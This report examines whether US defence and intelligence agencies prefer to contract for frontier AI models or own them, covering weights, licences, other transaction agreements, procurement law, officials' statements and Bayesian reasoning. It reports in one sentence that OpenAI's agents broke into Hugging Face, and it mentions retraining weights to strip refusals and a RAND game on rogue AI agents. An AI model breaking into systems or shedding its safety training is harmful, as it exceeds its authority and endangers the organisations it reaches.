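# Whether US defence and intelligence agencies prefer to contract for frontier AI or to own it

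## What it means to buy or to own a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. US defence and intelligence agencies pay to use models from private companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI under contract. They own neither the models nor the companies. Foster and Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attribute this arrangement to the Pentagon's need to rely on private firms, which drive the development of AI but did not drive that of many earlier defence technologies.

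Observers disagree about what the agencies want. Some think they prefer to buy from competing companies. Others think they want control over how the models behave and what they may use them for, and care little about who legally owns them. Still others think national security will eventually force the government into ownership, whatever its officials prefer today. All three views depend on what "buy" and "own" mean, and neither word has a single meaning when applied to an AI model.

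### Who decides

The national security establishment consists of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains nuclear weapons, and the White House and congressional bodies that direct them. A contract with a department may not cover every agency within it. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense, but according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's deal with the department does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

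Agency heads and their officials choose suppliers and sign contracts, within limits set by Congress, the president and the courts. Congress votes the money and writes procurement law, and the president gives orders to the agencies. Congress, the president and the secretary of defence have all shaped the use of one contract form, the other transaction agreement. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, recounts that Congress first let the Pentagon's research agency DARPA use the form in 1989 and later opened it to the whole defence department. In March 2025 the secretary made it the default for software, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer it for acquisitions. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, by the lawyer Trope, reports that in March 2026 a federal district court temporarily blocked the department's punitive measures against the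 AI company Anthropic.

The officials who sign AI contracts cannot nationalize a company. That would take the president and almost certainly Congress. The Pentagon could therefore want an arrangement it cannot bring about, and the White House could impose one the Pentagon never asked for.

### What there is to own

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. A government can own one layer and rent the rest. It might run its own model in a company's data centre, or a company's model in its own data centre.

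The weights are the most valuable single asset in the model layer. RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, defines them as all the parameters that a model learns when a developer trains it on massive datasets. They are stored as files of numbers, and anyone who loads them onto enough suitable computers can run the model without its developer. The holder can also train the model further on new material, which can weaken or remove its tendency to refuse certain requests. RAND's researchers compare the weights to a developer's crown jewels, and developers guard them closely. In an October 2023 statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it gave the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft. Other customers reached its most capable models through an interface that accepts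 requests and returns answers.

Owning a model's weights does not give an agency the means to build its successor. That takes the training code, the data, a very large number of chips, and people who know how to use them. An agency with a copy of today's best model can adapt it for years, but the copy will fall behind unless someone keeps supplying new ones. Even if the government owned the code, data and chips, it would still have to employ the people. Sitaraman and Pascal consider hiring technical staff critical because, they say, years of contracting out have left agencies dependent on consulting firms and short of people who can judge what a supplier is selling.

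A shareholder in an AI company owns part of the business and has whatever votes the shares carry, but has no right to take the company's model.

### From rented access to nationalization

The table lists eight arrangements, roughly in order of government control. Its answers describe the usual case, and a contract can change most of them.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off | Who can refuse a use | Who can see how it was trained |
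|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a company's cloud | Company | Company; the agency can stop using it | Company, through contract terms and filters | Company |
| Model installed on a classified network | Company makes new versions; the network's operator installs them | Whoever runs the servers | Company, on paper and through the model's training | Company |
| Licence with guaranteed rights | Agency or a contractor it picks, within the licence | Depends on who runs the servers | Agency, unless the licence reserves some uses | Agency, as far as the contract requires delivery of records |
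| Government-held copy of the weights | Agency | Agency | Agency in practice, though a licence may set limits | Company, unless it also hands over code and data |
| Equity stake | Company's managers | Company's managers | Company's managers; votes or a board seat bring influence | Company's managers; a board member can ask |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Contractor, under government direction | Government | Government | Government and contractor |
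| Government laboratory | Government staff | Government | Government | Government |
| Nationalization | Government, through the company it has taken | Government | Government | Government |

OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 is an unusually well-documented example of cloud access. OpenAI says it runs the "safety stack", the software around the model that checks how people use it, and can update that software as it sees fit. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the users, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, subject to clauses on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI published this account to defend a controversial deal, so its confidence that the safeguards will hold is the view of an interested party. The terms do show that a model can work on secret material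 while the company keeps the controls, because this cloud serves a classified environment.

Much then depends on who runs the servers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to put their systems on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified information (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). If such a network has no connection to the developer, the developer cannot monitor requests or send updates unless the operator cooperates. But the model still refuses what the developer trained it to refuse, and an agency without the right or the skill to retrain it has to ask for a different version. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found contract records showing that the Pentagon had sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". In its account of the February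 2026 agreement, OpenAI said it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

An agency can leave a supplier it dislikes, but leaving takes time. Anthropic's Claude models had reached classified users through the software company Palantir, according to *ΗΠΑ* (To Vima, 2026), a Greek newspaper report. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that would finish about seven months after the designation.

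A licence with guaranteed rights deals with this dependence in advance. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) sets out its general approach. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, names the main grades of licence. Unlimited rights let the government use, alter and share the material for any purpose. Government purpose rights allow the same uses for government work, including work by a rival contractor, but not for commercial sale. Restricted rights confine software to narrow uses. In August 2025 the department added a supplement on AI, which Trope reads as an attempt to secure the right to modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the original developer.

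The department learned the value of such rights from aircraft. A 2006 GAO report, cited by Trope, found that the services lacked technical data rights for the C-17, the F-22 and the C-130J, which limited their freedom to change how they maintained them. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* now tells programme managers to plan for software to pass to another contractor or to the government. For AI, permission to modify a model is of little use unless the contract also requires the company to deliver something engineers can modify, usually the weights.

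An agency can cheaply hold its own copy of an open-weight model, since anyone may download, run and adapt one under a licence. To Vima reports that the May 2026 deals with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI signalled an intention to offer such models for classified work, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks they often suit national security better because users can fully understand and adapt them. Huang sells open models, however, and the weights alone do not show how a developer trained them. Holding a copy makes an agency independent of the supplier, but a foreign military can download the same files.

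An equity stake is hard to rank by how much control it gives. A government with non-voting shares in an AI company would own part of the company but could not alter the model or see its training data, while an agency with no shares could do both under a sufficiently broad licence.

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the facility and its product, and a company runs it. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work this way, which lets the government direct the work while a contractor hires the scientists outside civil-service rules. A government laboratory employs its own staff. Either kind of laboratory could train a new model without the government taking over an existing company. Nationalization takes over a company that already has a model, along with its weights, code and computers, though the employees could still resign.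 The government can also increase its control over a company without taking ownership, through rules, contracts and pressure, which some writers call soft nationalization. One such instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth did not make these distinctions when he attacked Anthropic's terms before the Senate. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* quotes him likening them to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at." When the Air Force buys an aircraft, it takes possession, and Boeing cannot switch the aircraft off. With a hosted model, the agency buys a continuing service, and the company takes part in every use. Hegseth objected to the company's power to refuse, which the government could remove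 through a contract term, a copy of the weights or a takeover. An official who wants to "own" the military's AI might mean any of the arrangements in the last five rows of the table.

### The commercial-products rule

US law is not neutral between these arrangements, because the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 told agencies to prefer commercial products, broadly meaning things companies sell or offer to the general public. The editorial notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the federal code, trace the civilian agencies' version of the rule to section 8002 of that act. PolicyRisk's *Preference for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* gives the current text of the defence version, 10 U.S.C. 3453.

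The statute requires officials to state their needs as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics, so that commercial sellers can compete. They must research the market before drafting new specifications, and must consider whether they could use a commercial product by modifying it or by relaxing the requirement to a reasonable extent. If nothing commercial is suitable, they may turn to "nondevelopmental items", chiefly things a government has already had made, and only then to developing something new.

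Congress tightened the rule in December 2025. An agency may now buy a non-commercial product only after its head has determined that no suitable commercial or nondevelopmental product exists. The programme manager must confirm this in a memorandum signed by a senior acquisition official. According to PolicyRisk, another section, 10 U.S.C. 3457, lets agency heads treat the products of "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial even when those products would not otherwise qualify.

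These provisions do not ban ownership. Most of the duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and an agency can argue that no commercial model suits a given mission. The statute governs procurement, so a government laboratory that trained a model with its own staff would be buying chips and electricity, but not a model. Still, the law favours buying a commercial model, and doing so takes a defence official the least paperwork. Such a purchase is therefore much better evidence of what Congress prefers than of what the official would have chosen freely.

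### Other transaction agreements

An ordinary defence contract follows the standard rules and clauses of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An other transaction agreement is a binding contract outside that regulation. The two sides start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate intellectual property, accounting and oversight terms for each project. These agreements are meant to attract companies that find the standard terms too costly or too intrusive. For a prototype, the department must meet one of four conditions. The simplest is that at least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part. If the department chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award them the production work without further competition.

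According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these agreements are exempt from many of the laws on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing, although the department must still use competitive procedures as far as it can. Losing bidders have fewer and less certain ways to protest. For prototype projects above $500 million and follow-on production above $100 million, the department's leadership must find in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress must be notified. The public also sees less of these agreements because they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website, as the independent journalist Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*.

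The type of contract affects who can switch a model off. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working diligently until a dispute with the government is resolved, and a supplier that stops risks breaching the contract. Commercial contracts seldom include this duty, and other transaction agreements include it only if the parties write it in.

The Pentagon used this form for its first large frontier AI awards. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced them in July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and The Decoder identified them as prototype agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents Biddle obtained through a lawsuit, which show that the agreements cover more than the sale of software. All four provide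 for the Pentagon and the company to exchange information. The AI Now Institute, a research group that reproduces part of the article, quotes a passage under which the companies would help the department understand the risks of their next models "to avoid strategic surprise". A customer can therefore negotiate for early knowledge of a company's next model without owning the current one.

Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, proposes widening their use further. The department's own programme offices are more cautious once a product leaves the prototype stage. GAO examined 18 weapon systems, and officials for ten of them planned to move to standard contracts for production, citing a better view of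 the contractor's costs and less risk of overpaying.

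## How to tell what an agency prefers

Economists distinguish stated preference, which is what people say they want, from revealed preference, which is what their choices show they want. Choices are usually the better guide because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. But a choice reveals a preference only among the options available at the time. When an agency pays for access to a frontier model, it shows that it would rather have the model on those terms than do without. It shows a preference for contracting over owning only if the agency could also have owned a frontier model.

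Most officials who sign AI contracts never had the option of owning a model, because of limits on their powers and the commercial-products rule, and few of them have staff who could train a frontier model. An agency that could lawfully pay for its own model but spends the money on ships reveals something about its preferences, even if the model would have been expensive. Continued buying reveals very little about what an agency prefers if Congress refuses the money for a model or a pay cap keeps researchers away.

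### Three hypotheses

Agencies with three quite different preferences would all end up buying today.

An agency that prefers to contract for frontier AI would keep doing so even if it had the money, staff and legal authority to own it, perhaps because competing companies supply newer models than it could build.

An agency may want control of a model without caring whether it owns it. Such an agency wants to decide what the model may do, to alter it, and to keep it running when the supplier objects. Either ownership or a contract that guaranteed all this would satisfy it. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), governments end up controlling the strategic applications of every technology that has both civilian and major military uses, without owning the underlying physics or mathematics. The comparison doesn't show whether a government would want to own a model, because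 a model's weights can be owned and physics can't.

An agency may also contract for frontier AI even though it would prefer to own it, because it lacks the money, people, time or legal power to do so. It would stop contracting if that obstacle went away.

In principle, we could distinguish the three preferences by offering an agency everything it needs to own a model. An agency that prefers to buy would decline, one that wants to own would accept, and one that wants control would accept only if its contracts had not given it control. Nobody can run this test, but some real events resemble parts of it.

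A single agency's preference may also vary by use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, lists as an open question which dangerous capabilities the government will want to control alone. An agency could be content to rent a model for office work but want to own one that finds weaknesses in foreign networks.

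### What each kind of evidence can show

The table sets out what an observer should expect to see under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | The agency prefers to buy | It wants control | It would rather own but cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget requests | Licences and cloud access | Servers of its own; money to test and adapt purchased models | Training runs and the computers for them, which the White House or Congress then cuts |
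| Hiring | People who can compare products and manage contracts | Engineers who can test, adapt and host a model | Researchers who can train a model from scratch |
| Rights demanded in contracts | Ordinary commercial terms and an easy exit | Freedom to use and alter the model; continued supply during a dispute | Weights, training code and data |
| Requests to Congress for new powers | Faster purchasing | Power to compel supply or override a supplier's terms | Authority for a government laboratory or a takeover |
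| Response when a supplier refuses | Finds another supplier | Presses the supplier to give way, then finds one that accepts its terms | Finds another supplier for now and asks for a model of its own |
| Response to an offer of money to build | Declines | Accepts if contracts have not provided control | Accepts |
| Testimony, memoranda and released records | Praise for competition, in private as well as in public | Concern with refusals, access and who can switch the model off | Buying described in private as a stopgap |

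Published budget requests are limited evidence of what an agency prefers, because the White House budget office edits them before Congress sees them. If a request contains no money for a training run, the agency may never have asked for it, or the budget office may have removed it. An internal draft would show which. Computers are ambiguous evidence too, because many chips can either train a model or run one that somebody else trained. An observer would need to know how many chips the agency wanted and what it planned to do with them.

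Hiring is even harder to interpret. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners in government, industry, academia and nonprofits, concludes that most of the critical expertise for an AI-related national security crisis is outside government. An agency with few people who can build models may not want them, or may have tried and failed to recruit them. Unfilled vacancies for such people would therefore be better evidence than headcount that an agency wants to own frontier AI.

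Contract rights are more useful evidence because a supplier will charge more for broad rights or walk away, so the price an agency pays for them indicates how much it values them. Trope thinks the Pentagon was seeking the right to modify models in its 2025 guidance on AI. Seeking that right is consistent with wanting either control or ownership. A demand for the training code and data would help to distinguish the two, because an agency would need them mainly to build a successor to the model.

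Requests for new powers are evidence of what an agency prefers, because making them takes political effort. But an agency will seldom ask for what it expects Congress to refuse. One that wanted a national laboratory might ask only for faster purchasing because it could get that this year.

When a supplier refuses, an agency with an urgent need will look for another one whatever it prefers in the long run, so the search reveals little about that preference. Punishing the company that refused reveals more, because an agency that only wanted the product would have little reason to do so. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is therefore better evidence about control than about buying.

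Agencies are rarely offered money to build their own frontier AI, and what their answer shows depends on the terms. An agency may decline a one-off grant because it would have to cover the running costs itself, or because the money would come out of a programme it values more. Accepting may not mean it prefers to own the AI if it can spend the money on something else.

The most useful documents are those that officials wrote for colleagues before a decision. The contract records that Biddle obtained, in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates", are better evidence than a speech because nobody wrote them to persuade the public. But they concern how a model should behave and don't address who should own it.

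### A worked example with invented numbers

An observer can make these comparisons numerically with Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, the observer estimates the likelihood of the evidence, meaning the chance of seeing it if that hypothesis were true. The observer then multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by that likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. All the likelihoods here are invented, only to show how the method works.

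Suppose an observer thinks an agency is equally likely to prefer buying frontier AI, controlling it or owning it, and so gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. A supplier then refuses a request, and the agency turns to other suppliers. The observer thinks this has a 0.9 chance of happening if the agency prefers to buy, 0.7 if it prefers control and 0.6 if it prefers to own. Multiplying each by one third gives 0.30, 0.23 and 0.20, which add up to 0.73. Dividing each by that total gives updated probabilities of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The observer has learned little, because the event was likely under every hypothesis.

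Now suppose, from the same starting point, that the agency declined money to build its own model. An agency that wanted to own a model would very rarely do this, so the observer sets the likelihood of the refusal at 0.05 if the agency wants to own, 0.7 if it prefers to buy, and 0.4 if it wants control. The probability that the agency secretly wants to own falls from 0.33 to 0.04.

| Invented observation | Likelihood: buy / control / own | Probability afterwards: buy / control / own |
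|---|---|---|
| A supplier refused and the agency turned to other suppliers | 0.9 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.41 / 0.32 / 0.27 |
| The agency declined money to build its own model | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.35 / 0.04 |
| The agency paid much more for the right to alter a model and keep it running | 0.1 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.07 / 0.50 / 0.43 |

Declining the money is strong evidence against a wish to own, but much weaker evidence on whether the agency prefers buying or control. Paying extra for rights helps more to distinguish buying from control and less to rule out owning. Each act alone leaves a large doubt, but together they would strongly favour control. If the same agency did both, and the two acts were independent given its preference, the probabilities would be 0.18 for buying, 0.74 for control and 0.08 for owning.

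The result depends on the likelihoods, and people can reasonably disagree about those. Suppose the offer was a single year's funding and the agency doubted that it could hire anyone. An agency that wanted to own might then decline quite often, say with a likelihood of 0.3. The same refusal would leave probabilities of 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, so a wish to own would remain a serious possibility. An observer would also become far too confident by counting ten news reports of one change of supplier as ten observations instead of one.

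### Sources of error

An agency's public statements and purchases can reflect the president's policy rather than its own preference. The White House clears the written testimony that agencies send to Congress, and officials who disagree with that policy seldom say so on the record. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon to bring in frontier models faster for military users and intelligence analysts. A rush of contracts after that date shows that the department obeyed, but it is poor evidence of what the department would have done without the order.

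People also move between agencies and suppliers. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to speak well of buying from one. Officials who used to work for such a company may know better than anyone what its product cannot do. The reasons for a move can also be unclear. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, wondered whether officials had pressed OpenAI to accept a director the government approved of. The commenter offered no evidence, and companies often appoint retired generals for their knowledge and contacts.

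Because agencies can keep programmes and discussions secret, a lack of public evidence for a preference is weaker evidence that the agency doesn't hold it. A classified programme to train a model need not appear by name in a public budget, though a large one would need chips and electricity that outsiders might notice. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, until early 2026 the question of when a government would take an AI company out of private hands came up mostly among AI safety researchers, in speculative scenarios and in classified policy discussions. Officials may have stated clear preferences in the classified discussions without outsiders knowing.

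Finally, agencies within the same department may have different preferences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued for keeping Anthropic's Mythos model, without which it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The NSA kept its access despite the original ban on Anthropic. The ban therefore did not reflect the preference of the NSA, one of the Department of Defense's largest users of AI.

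Recommendations from advisory bodies can also mislead. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this as part of a growing demand for deeper government involvement. But the commission advises Congress. It doesn't run a laboratory or sign AI contracts for the Pentagon, and its recommendation doesn't show what the Pentagon would choose.

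### Surveys, forecasts and crisis games

Researchers could ask officials what they prefer instead of inferring it. In published surveys, interview studies and crisis games, researchers do not appear to have asked US national security officials directly whether they would rather buy frontier models or own them, although several of these studies have covered closely related questions.

The survey closest to this question is one that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in interviews. About 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47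 percent had worked in the Department of Defense and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions, and its section on governance covered ways of reducing risk, policy priorities and the trade-off between developing AI and limiting its dangers. The published outline of the questionnaire mentions no question about ownership.

The subject came up anyway when respondents described the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many complained that the government lacks technical staff and depends on companies whose claims it cannot check. Several wanted companies and government to share information, and opposed a "Manhattan Project" model because it would deepen reliance on a few firms. They were objecting to concentration among suppliers, so they might not oppose a project in a government laboratory. The complaint about dependence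 fits all three hypotheses, since an agency could respond by seeking more competition, stronger contract rights or a model of its own.

The survey's sample was not random, and the researchers acknowledge that it may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. It mixes serving officials with former ones, who no longer make decisions for an agency and may now work for suppliers. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili's warning that the survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in could have changed some respondents' minds about leaving such systems in private hands.

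In one part of the survey, respondents divided 100 points of funding among six areas of technology. They gave the most, 22 points on average, to the area that combined AI with software and cybersecurity. The same format would suit the question of ownership, with officials dividing a fixed budget among licences, servers for purchased models, and the training of a government model.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports predictions from a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts, whose past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and a Department of Energy laboratory. Participants assumed that by the end of 2035 a US developer would build a system that made AI research ten times faster. They estimated the chance that a government-led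 project would build and acquire the first such system. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model.

The average estimate was 34 percent, with 28 percent among the forecasters and 40 percent among the experts. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent. They gave 14 percent to a government-led consortium, 9 percent to a single contractor, 4 percent to a government laboratory, 4 percent to nationalization partway through, and 3 percent to legal compulsion of a company. If a government-led project succeeded, they put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it at 46 percent.

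These are estimates of what will happen, and agencies can end up with arrangements they did not want. The participants' reasons are more direct evidence of what agencies prefer. Four participants expected the government to support private companies rather than take the lead, for reasons such as pro-market principles or a lack of in-house expertise. The workshop's results group these reasons together, although pro-market principles would be a reason to prefer contracting, while a lack of expertise is an obstacle to ownership. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it and officials had recognised its importance. The workshop's definition excludes that case, so the 34 percent does not cover every route to government ownership of a model.

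RAND's crisis games come closer to showing a choice, because the players recommend a course of action to the president. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, counts 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, whose players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the most relevant scenario, Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company claims to have reached it already and asks for direct government support.

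Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted a framework for the government and the companies to work together. These measures would all help private developers, which fits a preference for leaving AI development to them. But the company in the scenario asks for help, so the players do not have to decide how to handle one that refuses to cooperate. The players also discuss the courses of action their staffs present, so the designers influence what they consider.

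RAND's other published scenarios are further from the subject because their crises don't depend on who owns a model. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report four runs in which a mock committee of the National Security Council responded to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A game that tested the choice between contracting for a model and owning it would need a company that refuses to cooperate, and players with enough money and legal authority to replace it or take it over.

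## The view that agencies prefer to buy from competing companies

In September 2026 two senior Pentagon officials spoke in favour of relying on private AI companies. One was Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering. On 16 September a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the government should take ownership stakes in the major AI companies. "I hope not," he answered, according to the Pakistani outlet BOL News. He argued that the leading American AI companies had become some of the world's largest businesses, and added, "We don't want government to get in the middle."

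When Michael spoke, the Trump administration had already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that carries special rights over some company decisions. Michael said he did not think the same approach should apply to AI. President Trump was less sure. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that two weeks later he told TIME magazine "I might". Michael was apparently not repeating a settled White House position, so his answer is better evidence of his own view.

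The other official was Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, whose office buys frontier models for the whole department. At a Punchbowl News event on 23 September, he said the department had "a great relationship with our frontier labs" and wanted to harness their "commercial dominance" for military purposes, MeriTalk reports. He was arguing against calls to slow AI development, and MeriTalk's account gives no sign that anyone asked him about ownership. His remarks show that he is content with his suppliers, but not what he would think of an alternative.

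Neither man proposed to leave the companies alone. Michael wants them to stay private, but in the CNBC interview he also warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power. In October, The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported that he would use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate with the government.

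### The reasons officials give

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a six-page memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January, gives the fullest account of why the department buys AI. Hegseth wanted to make the department an "AI-first" force, and he started seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. They range from battlefield experiments with AI to a portal that would give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. In the public text, Hegseth does not discuss whether the department should own a model. He assumes that private companies will keep making the best models, and focuses on how the military can adopt them faster than its rivals.

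Speed is the reason he stresses most. He wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old", and he told its AI office to get the newest ones to military users within 30 days of public release. The office must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys. A government copy of a company's weights would soon be too old to meet that standard, and a government laboratory would have to keep pace with several companies at once.

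In the ChinaTalk episode *Can AI Beat the Pentagon's Bureaucracy?*, Garrett Berntsen, a former State and Defense Department official, compared AI with the U-2 spy plane, which industry built in a secret programme with government money. AI developed much faster, he said, because so much of it came from the commercial world, and it has now advanced far beyond the government's ability to use it. Berntsen works for Accenture Federal Services, a contractor that sponsored the episode and has an interest in helping agencies catch up.

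Access to private capital is another reason to buy. Hegseth planned to use partnerships with AI companies to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that investors were putting into American AI. The four frontier AI contracts that the Pentagon awarded in July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than one percent of even $100 billion. An agency that buys access to a model shares the cost of training it with the company's other customers, but would bear the full cost of training a model for its own use.

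The companies also employ the people with the expertise. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the July 2025 awards were meant to let the department use "the technology and talent at these companies". Hegseth wanted some expertise inside the department too, so he ordered it to use its special hiring and pay powers and gave each part of it 60 days to submit a plan for recruiting AI specialists. But he presented these recruits as a way to speed up AI across the department, and did not ask for a team to train a frontier model.

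Finally, a buyer can change suppliers. Under the January strategy, managers who acquire AI systems must require modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another firm to replace a component without the main contractor's help. In principle, an agency could then swap one company's model in a planning tool for another's without rebuilding the tool.

Michael came to value having competing suppliers after the department's dispute with Anthropic. In a March report by Fortune (2026), he says of the AI companies, "I want to give them all the same exact terms because I need redundancy." In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, he promises that the department will never again be "single-threaded with any one model". He also admits that switching is hard, because connecting a model to classified systems takes far more work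 than putting software on a public cloud.

The strategy has a passage headed "Competition > Centralized Planning", which is mostly about the department's own staff. Hegseth wanted small teams inside the Pentagon to compete at putting AI to use, with projects keeping or losing their funding based on usage and results. The passage shows that he admires markets, but it doesn't commit the department to making AI companies compete for contracts.

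### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump made it general policy to buy AI from several companies, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role.

Under the first, adoption, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove obstacles to its use, and work closely enough with industry to give their staff the most advanced frontier models without delay. Under the second, adaptation, they are to start from commercial or open-source technology and fit it to the task, drawing on suppliers "large and small". They may develop AI internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The third, assurance, covers testing and reliability, and requires that no supplier be able to disable a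 system on which troops depend. Under the fourth, accountability, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI to censor speech, build in ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

Adoption and adaptation both imply that most of the technology will come from companies. Later in the memorandum, Trump gave the secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence units 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures. The new procedures had to let agencies quickly take on the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", so that national security staff would no longer have worse tools than the public.

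An agency could comply with the rule by buying from two companies of its choice. Trump set no minimum number of suppliers and did not require agencies to hold competitions or to have a second model ready for important missions.

Another provision could shrink the pool of suppliers. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in the memorandum, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the pillars to become contract requirements, which companies would have to accept before competing for this work.

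Trump's instructions on staff and computers also fit a policy of buying. He ordered a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on, and a plan for high-security computing centres. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, the centres are meant to "run future AI systems at scale", which suggests hosting models more than training them. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further.

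The memorandum is direct evidence of what the White House wants, but it cannot explain the July 2025 awards or the January strategy, which came earlier. The Pentagon had chosen to rely on commercial models before the memorandum, although the commercial-products rule was already pushing it to do so.

### What the Pentagon has bought

Under the July 2025 awards, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were to help the department build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), Doug Matty, who then ran the AI office, expected commercially available products to speed up the use of advanced AI in combat, intelligence and administration.

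The department may spend up to $200 million on each award, but DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* explains that it would pay for services as it ordered them. When DefenseScoop asked whether the department had ordered anything yet, an official declined to answer directly. Outsiders cannot easily check, since other transaction agreements do not appear on the government's spending website. The department could have obligated anything from almost nothing to the full $800 million, so the headline figure is weak evidence of how much it valued the models.

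In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use commercial models. The launch was hasty. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some staff had not heard of the project, and that people in one army office wondered whether the pop-up advertising it came from hackers.

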